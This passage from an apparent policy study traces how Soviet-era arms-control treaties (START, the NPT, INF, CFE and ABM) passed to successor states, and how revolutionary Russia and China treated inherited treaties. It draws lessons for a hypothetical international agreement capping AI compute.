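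The NPT also limited how the republics could share command. On 30 December 1991 the leaders of the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association of former Soviet republics, agreed that Russia's president would decide on any nuclear use, in agreement with the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Bunn and Rhinelander thought this was lawful as long as it gave those three leaders no more than a veto, since some NATO countries that hosted American weapons had similar vetoes when the NPT was negotiated. If the Commonwealth had been able to order a launch by majority vote, Russia would have been transferring control of the weapons, which the NPT forbids.

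### What Ukraine asked for

Ukraine had leaned towards giving the weapons up even before independence. In July 1990, four years after the Chornobyl reactor disaster, the Rada declared that the republic would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear arms. Soon after independence, officers of the rocket army stationed in Ukraine spent a day with defence and foreign ministry officials working out what an independent nuclear force would require. The warheads had a service life of 10 to 15 years, which for many would end in the 1990s. Ukraine had no test site and no obvious source of tritium, a gas that boosts the explosion and decays over time. The force would cost at least billions of dollars. The government kept the study to itself, perhaps because publishing it would have weakened its bargaining position.

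Ukraine then bargained over the terms, seeking security promises, payment for the uranium, help with the cost of destroying missiles and silos, and a say in how the weapons would be eliminated. Nationalists in the Rada wanted more, and their position hardened during 1993. In April, 162 of the 450 deputies signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state. In July, the Rada voted 226 to 15 for a foreign policy doctrine that claimed ownership of the weapons.

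Yeltsin and Kravchuk seemed to have reached a deal at Massandra, in Crimea, in September 1993. All the warheads would go to Russia within two years of ratification, and Ukraine would get reactor fuel made from the warheads' uranium. The deal collapsed almost immediately. Critics in Kyiv said Kravchuk had given away too much, and the Russians accused one of his advisers of striking the word "all" from the text on transferring weapons. The United States had been content to leave the matter to the two presidents, but now became directly involved.

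On 18 November the Rada ratified START with conditions that defeated the purpose of the Lisbon Protocol. It renounced Ukraine's promise to join the NPT as soon as possible, and it accepted the elimination of only 36 percent of the launchers and 42 percent of the warheads in Ukraine. These were roughly the proportions by which START would have cut the whole Soviet arsenal, so the deputies were in effect claiming Ukraine's proportional share of what the Soviet Union could have kept.

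Negotiators from the United States, Russia and Ukraine reached a settlement in Washington in early January, and Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine would send every strategic warhead to Russia in return for fuel rods for its power stations, American money for dismantling, and security assurances once it had joined the NPT. The exchange would happen in stages, with Ukraine handing over at least 200 warheads and Russia delivering fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium within ten months. The Russian atomic ministry could not afford to start, so the United States advanced it $60 million.

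The presidents put two promises in private letters. Kravchuk committed Ukraine to finishing the warhead transfers by 1 June 1996, a date he did not want the Rada to see. Yeltsin agreed to pay for the uranium in the tactical weapons already removed, but feared that publishing this would bring similar demands from other republics. The two governments later settled that payment by cutting Ukraine's energy debt by $400 million to $520 million. They also agreed that Ukrainian experts could watch Russia dismantle the strategic warheads.

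On 3 February 1994 the Rada ratified START again, by 260 to 3 and without the conditions. It still had not approved the NPT when Leonid Kuchma defeated Kravchuk in that summer's election. American officials knew less about Kuchma than about Kravchuk, and Vice President Al Gore stopped in Kyiv two weeks after the inauguration to press Ukraine to finish joining the treaty. Kuchma took the NPT to the Rada, which approved it on 16 November by 301 to 8, but with language that declared Ukraine an owner of nuclear arms. Russia rejected that language. The Americans suggested that Kuchma submit the Rada's approval with a diplomatic note stating that Ukraine was joining as a non-nuclear state, and the negotiators agreed on the note's wording a few hours before the ceremony.

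On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the NPT, the five parties to START exchanged their ratification documents, and the treaty entered into force. This was forty months after it was signed and almost three years after the Soviet Union ended. Until then, its limits were not legally binding on any of the parties.

### Codes, guards and money

On 25 December 1991 Gorbachev handed the Soviet launch codes to Yeltsin, and the codes stayed in Moscow. Both governments said that, under a later arrangement, a missile in Ukraine could be launched only on orders from both the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and the Ukrainian president. American officials thought Ukraine might be able to bypass this requirement, though they considered Russian warnings about it overstated.

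Soviet soldiers stationed in Ukraine could swear loyalty to the new state, leave the army or go to Russia. Ukrainian forces alone guarded the spare missile warheads and cruise missile charges stored in bunkers, and they also manned the launch posts and bombers. When some American officials remarked in the autumn of 1993 that Russian troops must be guarding the stored warheads, the Ukrainians asked why they thought so. Russian officers had served alongside the Ukrainians and were not very worried, but they had removed the firing devices from the stored warheads as a precaution.

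Bunn and Rhinelander had written that the NPT obliged Russia to stop Ukrainian troops from seizing the weapons by force. No one had to use force, because the guards switched allegiance without leaving their posts. Guards and engineers at a data centre could do the same if their state broke up. The successor states would then have chips they could use immediately, unless the designers had made the chips depend on something those states lacked, as Ukraine lacked the devices needed to fire the weapons.

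American money also did much to get the weapons dismantled. Congress created the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction programme in November 1991, with an initial $400 million to help dismantle Soviet weapons. By the time of the Trilateral Statement, Washington had promised nearly $800 million to the four successor states with nuclear weapons, including at least $175 million for Ukraine. Annual funding for such work later passed $1 billion across three agencies, according to Woolf (2011).

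At first the United States would give Ukraine no money until the Rada had ratified the Lisbon Protocol and approved the NPT. In June 1993 the Clinton administration offered to start paying once Ukraine began taking warheads off its missiles. Ukraine soon started removing warheads from 20 older missiles, and by late November it had begun on the newest ones, while the Rada was still attaching conditions to ratification.

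In Belarus, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the money paid for an incinerator to burn about 1,000 tons of rocket fuel and supported the removal of 81 missile launcher foundations. In Ukraine it helped cut up bombers and destroy silos, the last of which was destroyed in October 2001. The *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, listed 7,616 warheads deactivated and 926 long-range missiles, 498 silos and 155 bombers destroyed by May 2013. These totals cover the whole former Soviet Union, including Russia, so they include far more than the work done under the Lisbon Protocol.

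In February 1993 the United States also agreed to buy 500 tons of Russian weapons uranium, diluted into reactor fuel, over twenty years, and told Russia that Ukraine had to receive a fair share. The contract made it possible to value a warhead in money or fuel rods, and the $60 million that started the exchange was an advance on it.

### Did the law work, or the money?

The outcome can be read as a success of state succession. Four states took over the Soviet Union's obligations under a treaty that had never been in force. Three of them gave up nuclear weapons, all the warheads had left their territory by the end of 1996, and the NPT's list of nuclear powers stayed at five. Bunn and Rhinelander, writing in 1993 when the result was still in doubt, credited the argument for continuity with helping to persuade the republics that only one of them should emerge as a nuclear power. The NPT also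 discouraged refusal, because a nuclear Ukraine would have had no recognised place in the treaty and could have expected to lose aid, trade and loans.

On the other reading, the new states gave up the weapons because of American money and Russian custody, and the legal documents recorded the result. The Rada's two votes on START are the best evidence for this. The treaty, the deputies and the law were the same in November 1993 and February 1994, but in between Ukraine had received its terms on fuel, money and assurances. The arsenal was also losing value every year. Ukraine lacked the codes and much of the support that the warheads needed, so a delay did less harm to Washington and Moscow than it would have if Ukraine could have used the weapons at once. Belarus is further evidence that legal commitments were not enough, because it had ratified START and joined the NPT by July 1993, yet President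 Alexander Lukashenko later threatened twice to keep some weapons if NATO placed nuclear weapons in Poland.

Money and custody explain more than the law does about when the weapons left, but less about where they went. Without the NPT, it is hard to see why the United States would have paid for every warhead to go to Russia. Some officials in the Bush administration wanted Ukraine to keep a nuclear force as protection against Russia, but Baker overruled them, largely because he thought nuclear rivalry between Russia and its neighbours would be dangerous.

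The conditions that helped in the Soviet case would be weaker for an AI agreement. No treaty limits the number of states that may own large clusters of chips. A breakaway government could run a cluster without codes from a foreign capital, and the cluster would be most valuable in its first few years, while that government was bargaining. There was also time to negotiate over the Soviet weapons, because nobody expected Ukraine to fire its missiles during three years of argument. A new state with three years of unrestricted training runs could do most of what a compute cap was meant to prevent.

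### The assurances fail, and so does a later treaty

The United States, Russia, Britain and Ukraine signed the Budapest Memorandum on the day START entered into force. The first three promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it except in self-defence. American officials had designed the memorandum as a political commitment so that it would not need the Senate's consent. They always wrote "assurances" because "guarantees" suggested the kind of protection NATO allies receive. Most of the text repeated promises the signatories had already made elsewhere. They had to seek help for Ukraine from the Security Council only if it faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, and for any other violation they had to consult one another.

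Russia seized and annexed Crimea in early 2014 and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. In March 2014 President Vladimir Putin suggested that the overthrow of Ukraine's president the month before might have produced a new state, with which Russia had signed no binding agreements. The principle Taft applied in the Tinoco case rules out this argument. Ukraine's last warhead had left almost eighteen years earlier, so it had nothing to withhold in response. Russia invaded the whole country on 24 February 2022. The swap of warheads for fuel had worked because each side could stop if the other did, but the assurances had to hold indefinitely after Ukraine had finished its part. Any state asked to scrap its chips or factories in return for promises would be right to consider this difference.

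START I ran its full fifteen years, to December 2009, although the Soviet Union, one of its two signatories, dissolved before it took effect. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in April 2010 to cap each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, ended without any break in government in either country. The two countries extended it for five years in February 2021. In early 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the central limits (Woolf, 2023, *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control*). In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired, but without verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently never replied to the Kremlin, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

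Putin had been president since 2012, and the American presidency had changed hands only by election. In November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that at the start of December there were still no negotiations on a replacement for New START.

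## The missile-defence, intermediate-range missile and conventional forces treaties after 1991

The end of the Soviet Union also removed a party from three other arms-control treaties. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were in force between Washington and Moscow. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed by 22 states in November 1990, still needed ratifications. The INF Treaty passed to new parties with hardly any argument, and the CFE Treaty after five months of bargaining. The dispute over the ABM Treaty lasted ten years and was never settled. Much of the difference came from what each treaty allowed its parties to keep.

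### The INF Treaty and a limit of zero

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had finished destroying theirs by June 1991 (Ivanova 2026, *History of Strategic Arms Limitation Agreements*). The Soviet Union scrapped 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. After that, the parties mainly had to refrain from building more and let inspectors in.

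New states can each inherit a limit of zero in full, just as each half of the imaginary federation could inherit a ceiling on training runs. The total for the former Soviet territory is still zero. Belarus and Ukraine joined Russia in carrying out the intermediate-range missile treaty through agreements in its Special Verification Commission, where the parties dealt with practical problems. Kazakhstan also took part. The US Senate neither asked to review these arrangements nor had an opportunity to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000), a briefing for members of Congress.

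The INF Treaty ended in 2019 without a change of regime in the United States or Russia, which had accused each other of violations for years. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August. Belarus remained in the treaty after the two main parties had left, and in September President Lukashenko said it would keep to the terms. This required little of Belarus, which had no such missiles of its own. In December 2025 he announced that Russia's Oreshnik, a missile in the range the treaty had banned, was in Belarus.

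### The CFE Treaty and 13,150 tanks

The CFE Treaty let NATO and the Warsaw Pact each keep 20,000 tanks between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It also limited each side's armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Warsaw Pact countries separately agreed that the Soviet Union could have 13,150 of their 20,000 tanks. Like START, the treaty was not yet in force when the Soviet Union dissolved, so the continuity rule did not cover it. Each of the eight new states with territory in the treaty's area had to choose to accept it.

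Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also had Soviet troops on their soil, but they regarded the troops as occupiers and feared that joining the treaty would make the occupation look legitimate. In October 1991 the parties agreed to count the weapons there against the Soviet total, and Russia later took responsibility for them.

Russia first claimed the whole conventional forces treaty for itself, as it had with START. According to a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the Russian representative told a meeting at NATO headquarters on 10 January 1992 that only Russia needed to ratify and that it would make any adjustments with the other republics afterwards. Every other government present disagreed. Six days later Russia asked for two-thirds of the Soviet Union's ground weapons, which Ukraine in particular opposed. A group of mostly senior officers then spent three months looking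 for a formula to divide the weapons. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which were at war over Nagorno-Karabakh, each complained that its proposed share of tanks was too small.

The eight states signed a division in Tashkent on 15 May 1992. For tanks, it came out as follows.

| State | Tanks allowed | Share of the Soviet ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 48.7% |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 31.0% |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 13.7% |
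| Armenia | 220 | 1.7% |
| Azerbaijan | 220 | 1.7% |
| Georgia | 220 | 1.7% |
| Moldova | 210 | 1.6% |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 13,150 | 100% |

Russia had asked for two-thirds of the tank ceiling, about 8,770 tanks, and settled for some 2,370 fewer. It did get 67 percent of the combat aircraft. Armenia and Azerbaijan received identical allowances in every category. Kazakhstan received none because most of its territory lies east of the Urals, outside the treaty's area, and it had no Soviet weapons in the part to the west.

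The *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992), reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, limits the eight successors' combined allowances to the Soviet ceiling. A state that wants more tanks needs the agreement of every interested successor, and a cut by one does not in itself entitle another to an increase. The eight also promised to accept, for the first 120 days, at least as many inspections in total as the Soviet Union would have had to. The *Final Document of the Extraordinary Conference of the States Parties* (1992), published by Overheid.nl, records that all 29 parties met in Oslo on 5 June, noted the division of the allowances and confirmed that the successors' combined duty to destroy weapons would match the Soviet one.

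The other parties cared about the total and let the successor states divide it, much as in the Lisbon Protocol. This worked because tanks are countable and more or less interchangeable, and because a state with only 220 tanks still has a useful force. It also helped that the Soviet Union had given the other parties detailed figures on its weapons when it signed, and that the Tashkent agreement kept those figures in force. Successor states could divide a cap of two million covered chips in the same way if a reliable register of chips already existed.

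The successors did less well at dividing up the duty to destroy weapons. The Soviet Union would have had to destroy 7,575 tanks under the treaty's main terms. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reduction Years*, the successors together declared 1,789 fewer in December 1992, a shortfall of almost a quarter. Armed groups outside government control held some of the equipment in the Caucasus, and nobody would claim the broken-down vehicles that the Russian army had left behind. Armenia and Azerbaijan reported more weapons than the Tashkent agreement allowed, yet declared that they had none to destroy. They also wanted credit for weapons lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow. By November 1994 the gap in tanks had narrowed to 539, but the gap in armoured vehicles had grown from 819 to 1,394. Chips covered by an AI agreement could go undeclared in the same way if a civil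 war left a data centre that no government admitted to owning.

### Starting before everyone had ratified

The CFE Treaty could enter into force only ten days after all 29 parties had deposited their ratifications. The parties wanted this done by a summit in Helsinki on 9 and 10 July 1992, but in mid-June eleven had still not finished ratifying. Armenia, Belarus and Kazakhstan were certain to be late, and the Belarusian parliament did not meet until the autumn. The other 26 states held more than 90 percent of the weapons.

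Lynn Hansen, the chief American negotiator, decided that the parties should apply the whole treaty provisionally, carrying it out before it was formally in force. Government lawyers in Washington rejected the idea. Hansen won the argument, which he remembered as "a bit of a screaming match", according to the history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Leading senators went along with the plan, although Bunn and Rhinelander point out that the treaty explicitly required every party to ratify it before it took effect.

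All 29 states signed a one-page agreement in Helsinki on 10 July, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Provisional Application of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1992) reproduces. They agreed to apply every provision of the treaty from 17 July for 120 days, or until it entered into force if that came sooner, and to keep counting all its deadlines from 17 July afterwards. Belarus and Kazakhstan deposited their ratifications on 30 October, and the treaty entered into force on 9 November, less than a week before the 120 days ran out. The parties had 40 months from 17 July to finish their reductions, so the late ratifications did not delay that deadline.

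Provisional application would probably not have prevented START's long delay, because the Rada was withholding ratification to get better terms, whereas the last states to ratify the CFE Treaty were only slow. Under article 25 of the 1969 Vienna Convention, a state can normally end provisional application just by telling the others that it does not intend to join. If the parties to an AI agreement were willing but their parliaments were slow, provisional application would still be an easy way to get inspectors into data centres months earlier.

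The CFE Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by more than thirty years, and no later coup or dissolution ended it. Russia suspended its participation in 2007, stopped attending the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and withdrew on 7 November 2023 (Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia's withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023)). NATO's members responded by suspending the treaty. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, justified the American suspension as a response to a fundamental change of circumstances, citing Russia's withdrawal and its war against Ukraine, another party to the treaty (*Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023)). Hungary had failed with the same argument over the Danube dams. Here, as in *Racke*, a stable party used it against a partner that had changed. On 5 December 2026 Russia's delegate in Vienna, Yulia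 Zhdanova, said that talks with the West on conventional arms were not viable unless they dealt with the causes of the present crisis (Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026)).

### The ABM Treaty and its single site

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles because each government expected that if one side could defend its territory, the other would build more missiles to get through. After a 1974 amendment, each side could protect either its capital or one missile field, with at most 100 launchers within a radius of 150 kilometres. The Soviet Union had put its launchers around Moscow.

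The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty was in force in 1991, so the continuity rule applied to it. Secretary of State James Baker said in January 1992 that Washington expected the new states to abide by the treaty. But if each of the fifteen had inherited the Soviet Union's rights as well as its duties, each could have claimed a site with 100 launchers, for a total of 1,500 on former Soviet territory against 100 in the United States. Bunn and Rhinelander thought the continuity rule could not produce this result, for the same reason that it could not make four of the new states nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

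The successor states also could not divide the 100 launchers as they had divided the tanks. Equal shares would have given each of the fifteen states six or seven, too few to defend a capital against a serious attack, and would have created fifteen sites where the treaty allowed one. An AI agreement that let each power run a single monitored centre for training above the ceiling would have the same problem if one of the powers broke up.

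Russia was the obvious successor to the one missile-defence site that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the Soviet Union, but it could not comply with the treaty alone. The treaty required any new early-warning radar to be on the edge of a party's own territory, facing outwards, and banned the transfer of missile-defence equipment to other countries. The Soviet Union had left two radars in Ukraine and one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, as well as a test range in Kazakhstan. Russia was also building a new radar in Belarus. The Congressional Research Service explains that Russia therefore wanted other republics in the treaty.

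Ten members of the Commonwealth of Independent States resolved at a summit in Bishkek on 9 October 1992 to implement the treaty's terms "as applied to their territories", taking account of each one's security interests. The resolution did not settle who held the right to the site. Ukraine sent a delegation to the next meeting of the Standing Consultative Commission, the treaty's supervisory body, which only Americans and Soviets had attended until then.

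Formal talks on succession to the ABM Treaty began in late 1993. The Pentagon wanted few new parties because the United States might later need their consent to amend the treaty, but the White House chose to let any former Soviet republic join. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine showed interest, and they signed a memorandum with the United States on 26 September 1997. It allowed the four states one missile-defence site and 15 launchers at test ranges between them. It also redefined "national territory" as their combined territories, as the Lisbon Protocol had done for START, so the radars in Ukraine and Belarus counted as inside it. Russia could keep using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those countries agreed.

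The memorandum solved the technical problem but stalled in Washington. The Clinton administration argued that it did not need the Senate's approval, because the president decides who succeeds to a treaty and the limits had not changed. Many in Congress objected that it placed obligations on states that had not had them before and changed the territory the treaty covered. In May 1997 the Senate made its approval of an unrelated change to the CFE Treaty conditional on a promise to submit the memorandum. Clinton agreed to submit it once the Russian parliament had approved START II, a further treaty on nuclear cuts. The parliament did so in April 2000, but Clinton never sent the memorandum to the Senate.

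Ukraine's parliament approved the memorandum by 294 votes to 1, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU*. By November 2001 all four successors had ratified it, Russia with conditions, and the United States was the only signatory that had not.

### Whether the ABM Treaty died with the Soviet Union

Many opponents of the memorandum wanted to protect the Senate's role, but their larger aim was a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty prohibited. Soon after the Soviet collapse, the Heritage Foundation's *Recognizing the Obvious, Bush Should Declare The ABM Treaty Dead* urged the elder President Bush to announce that the United States would stop observing the treaty in six months. In 1998 Douglas Feith, a former Pentagon official, and George Miron, a former Justice Department lawyer, set out the legal case that the treaty no longer bound the United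 States. In September that year Senator Trent Lott and several colleagues wrote to Clinton taking the same position.

*Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong*, by the lawyers Rivkin and Casey (2000), makes the fullest case that the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty ended with the Soviet Union. They argued that a treaty between two states ends when one of them disappears, unless a successor both continues the old state's legal identity and can carry out everything it promised. In their view Russia met neither condition, because it had lost too much territory to be the same state and could not carry out the treaty without the radars that were now abroad. They also cited Washington's own conduct as evidence. The State Department's annual list of treaties still described the Soviet ones as under review, and they argued that the United States would not have needed a memorandum on succession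 in 1997 if succession had happened automatically.

The Lawyers Alliance for World Security, an arms-control group, answered that the first Bush administration had accepted Russia as the Soviet Union's successor in 1992. Russia had said from the start that it was bound. Clinton wrote in May 1998 that the United States and Russia "clearly are Parties", according to the Heritage Foundation's *The ABM Treaty with Russia*. But in November 1997 he had told a congressman that simply recognising Russia, or all the republics, as successors would not have preserved the original bargain. His administration therefore had to maintain both that the memorandum was necessary and that it changed nothing of substance.

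The claim that Russia was a new state is the weakest part of the case that the ABM Treaty lapsed. The United States had already accepted that Russia would take the Soviet Union's place on the Security Council and under the NPT. A state can also lose much of its territory without becoming a new one. When Pakistan broke away in 1947, the UN's chief legal officer advised that India continued as the old state, with all its treaty rights and obligations. The argument about the radars is stronger, because they made the original terms unworkable for Russia alone, but that might equally be a reason to amend the treaty.

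In November 2001, lawyers still disagreed about whether the ABM Treaty had survived the Soviet Union's collapse. That month, two Justice Department officials, Yoo and Delahunty (2001), advised the White House on suspending parts of the treaty in *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty*. They thought there was a strong argument that the treaty had not survived. If it had, they added, Russia was now the only other party, because the 1997 memorandum on succession had never taken effect.

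The legal question was real, but it stayed open because opponents of the ABM Treaty in Congress saw a vote on the memorandum as a chance to reopen the whole treaty. The Senate had not objected to similar executive agreements that added new parties to the INF and CFE treaties. Approving the memorandum would have taken two-thirds of the senators voting, so a third plus one could have blocked it. If the 1972 treaty had said that any successors would share one site, the Senate would have approved that rule with the rest of the treaty and had nothing to vote on in 1997. A clause on successors would help an AI agreement in the same way, because it also commits the party whose government has not fallen.

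The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty rather than rely on the argument that it had lapsed. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice under the treaty's withdrawal clause. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the diplomatic notes sent to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. In them the United States mentioned that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist in 1991, but gave the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction as its reason for leaving. Giving notice ensured that the treaty would end even if it had not already lapsed. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

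## Russia after 1917 and China after 1949

The founders of the Soviet state held that a revolution frees a government from its predecessor's promises, nearly the opposite of the position Russia took in 1992 when it claimed the Soviet Union's treaties as its own. China's communists claimed a narrower version of the same freedom in 1949. Both claims contradict the rule that governments inherit treaties, but no court could make either regime comply. Their choices therefore show fairly well what a revolutionary government does with old commitments when it feels free to choose among them.

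### Secret treaties and cancelled debts

Russia had two revolutions in 1917. The first, in March, overthrew the tsar, and the Provisional Government that followed promised to honour his alliances and repay his loans. The second, in November, brought Lenin's communist party, the Bolsheviks, to power. They inherited the same treaties and debts but treated them quite differently.

Within weeks of the Bolsheviks taking power, Leon Trotsky, who ran foreign affairs, began publishing the secret agreements that Russia had made with its wartime allies. One promised Russia Constantinople and the Turkish Straits after the war, and another divided much of the Ottoman Empire's Arab territory between Britain and France. Publishing them meant giving up Russia's own claim, though a government about to leave the war had little chance of getting the territory. Nobody could make the texts secret again. An AI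 agreement would carry a similar risk, because each side would hold records of the other's data centres, chips and security, and a revolutionary government could publish or sell them.

The Central Executive Committee's *Decree on Annulment of State Loans* (1918) then cancelled, with effect from December 1917, all state loans made under the "landowners and bourgeoisie". Yakov Sverdlov, chairman of the Soviet legislature, signed it on 3 February 1918. It cancelled foreign loans "absolutely and without exception", as the American ambassador reported in *The Ambassador in Russia (Francis) to the Secretary of State*. The total was 60 billion roubles, according to the Presidential Library's *The decree on abolition of the state loans*. Russians had lent 44 billion of this and foreigners 16 billion, so almost three-quarters of the loss fell on Russians. Poorer Russians with no more than 10,000 roubles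 in bonds were to get certificates for a new Soviet loan. Among the foreigners, French savers held most of the pre-war bonds, while Britain had lent the most during the war.

The lenders had some warning in December 1905, when the Petersburg soviet, a workers' council that Trotsky helped lead, announced that a victorious people would not recognise the Romanovs' debts. Police arrested the council's leaders the next day, according to Against the Current (2018).

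Nineteen Allied and neutral governments rejected the decree within weeks and said they would insist on compensation, according to *Russia's Repudiated Loans*, a 1918 report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. But the U.S. State Department's *Decree of the Soviet government repudiating all foreign state loans* records that Britain temporarily paid interest on the Russian debt and that the Russian embassy in Washington used its bank balances for the same purpose. The Provisional Government's diplomats still ran that embassy, although their government had fallen.

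### The argument at Genoa

In April 1922 the European powers met Soviet Russia at Genoa to discuss rebuilding the continent's economy. They wanted Russia to accept its old debts and foreigners' claims for lost property before turning to anything else. The Soviet delegation replied on 11 May, and the American ambassador in Rome forwarded a translation to Washington in *The Ambassador in Italy (Child) to the Secretary of State*.

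The delegates relied heavily on precedent. Revolutionary France had declared in 1792 that "the sovereignty of peoples is not bound by the treaties of tyrants", and it later paid only a third of its national debt. The United States, they said, had repudiated the treaties of its predecessors, Britain and Spain. They regarded the war debts as cancelled because Russia had left the war and gained nothing from the victory. They argued that the remaining debts should be offset by the damage that Allied troops and the Allied blockade had done during Russia's civil war, citing an 1872 arbitration that made Britain pay the United States $15.5 million for losses caused by the *Alabama*, a ship that had fought for the South in the American Civil War.

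These precedents were weaker than they looked. The United States had been a new state, and lawyers later recognised that former colonies could claim a clean slate, but Russia in 1917 was an old state with a new government. France had been strong enough to get away with its conduct, but other governments had never accepted it as a rule. Taft rejected the general argument the following year in the Tinoco case.

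The delegates themselves were willing to give up the principle in return for a loan of a size fixed in advance. In the same reply, they offered to take on the overthrown governments' obligations, apart from the war debts, and to drop their counterclaims. According to International Viewpoint's *In 1922 creditor powers again attempt to subjugate the Soviets*, the creditors were prepared to write down the war debts but offered credit only to their own traders. They also wanted a tribunal of four foreigners and one Russian to rule on nationalised property. The talks failed at Genoa and again at The Hague that July, and by then the two sides disagreed at least as much about money as about law.

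Germany had already made a separate deal with Soviet Russia at nearby Rapallo on 16 April, in which the two countries gave up their financial claims on each other. Germany's waiver of claims over nationalised property applied only if Moscow paid no other country for similar losses. Most holders of tsarist bonds waited for decades and got little or nothing. Britain and the Soviet Union settled their old claims in 1986, and Russia agreed in the 1990s to pay France $400 million.

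### Brest-Litovsk

The Bolsheviks also dropped a treaty they had signed themselves. On 3 March 1918, after a German advance that met almost no resistance, they made peace at Brest-Litovsk with Germany, Austria-Hungary, Bulgaria and the Ottoman Empire. Russia gave up Poland, Ukraine, Finland and the Baltic provinces, along with about a third of its population. Lenin wanted a breathing space and expected a revolution in Germany to undo the terms. In August his government also agreed to pay Germany six billion marks.

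The revolution reached Berlin on 9 November. Two days later the armistice with the Western Allies required Germany to renounce the treaty, and on 13 November the Soviet government declared it void, just over eight months after it was signed. Austria-Hungary had broken up by then.

Lenin had correctly predicted the German revolution, but Germany's defeat on the Western Front probably did more to end the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk, since the Allies would have imposed the same armistice terms on the emperor. Germany had forced Russia to sign, and Russia had no reason to comply once that force was gone. A compute cap that one power accepted only under threat would be just as fragile, whichever of the two governments fell first.

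### What Soviet Russia took back

Moscow had claimed freedom from the tsar's treaties in general, but it resumed a good many of them.

| Year | Commitment from before 1917 | What Moscow gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Red Cross conventions | Protection for its own wounded and prisoners |
| Mid-1920s | Membership of the postal and telegraph unions | Mail and cables across its borders |
| 1925 | Metre Convention of 1875 | Common standards for trade and science |
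| 1925 | Portsmouth peace treaty with Japan, 1905 | Japanese recognition and the return of northern Sakhalin |
| 1955 | Hague Conventions on the laws of war, as far as they fitted the UN Charter | A settled legal position on the rules of war |

The Portsmouth treaty was the most awkward of these. It had ended a war that the tsar lost and given Japan the southern half of Sakhalin. The Soviet government accepted that the treaty remained in force but denied sharing political responsibility for the tsar's decision to sign it. The two countries left their other pre-1917 agreements for a later conference.

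Leaving old treaties in doubt could also hurt the country that did it. When Germany invaded in 1941, the Soviet government offered to observe the Hague rules if Germany did the same, but Germany ignored the offer. German officials cited the uncertain status of Soviet treaty commitments to justify their treatment of Soviet prisoners, about three million of whom died. Hitler's government would almost certainly have found another excuse if the Soviet Union had clearly accepted the old treaties.

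### China's treaty-by-treaty review

China's communists were more cautious. On 29 September 1949, two days before Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic, the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (1949) adopted a Common Programme that served as a temporary constitution. Article 55 told the new government to examine the treaties of the Kuomintang, the nationalist party that had lost the civil war, and to "recognize, abrogate, revise, or re-negotiate them according to their respective contents". No treaty lapsed automatically, but the government could abrogate any of them.

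The Communist government kept the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Republic of China, under the Kuomintang, had joined it in 1929. In July 1952 Zhou Enlai, the premier and foreign minister, recognised that accession and promised to observe the protocol as long as the other parties did. Beijing was then accusing the United States, which had not ratified the protocol, of using germ weapons in Korea. Keeping the protocol placed little burden on China and strengthened the accusation.

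In 1945 the Kuomintang government signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that accepted the loss of Outer Mongolia and gave Moscow special rights in Manchuria, including a share in the railways and a naval base. After the communists took power in China, Stalin at first wanted to leave the treaty formally in place. In February 1950 the two communist governments replaced it with an alliance, and Moscow promised to give up its rights in the railways and the base. China regained the railways in 1952, but the old treaty's largest concession survived because Mongolia stayed independent.

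China's new government put practical needs ahead of principle in Hong Kong, which Britain held under nineteenth-century treaties that Beijing considered unequal. According to *Article 55*, on the website The Common Program of The People's Republic of China 1949-1954, the government exempted border treaties from its review. It also left Hong Kong and Macao alone because China needed them as ports for trade with capitalist countries, especially once the United Nations had imposed an embargo. The decision caused some protest at home.

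### Inspecting Taiwan after the world stopped recognising its government

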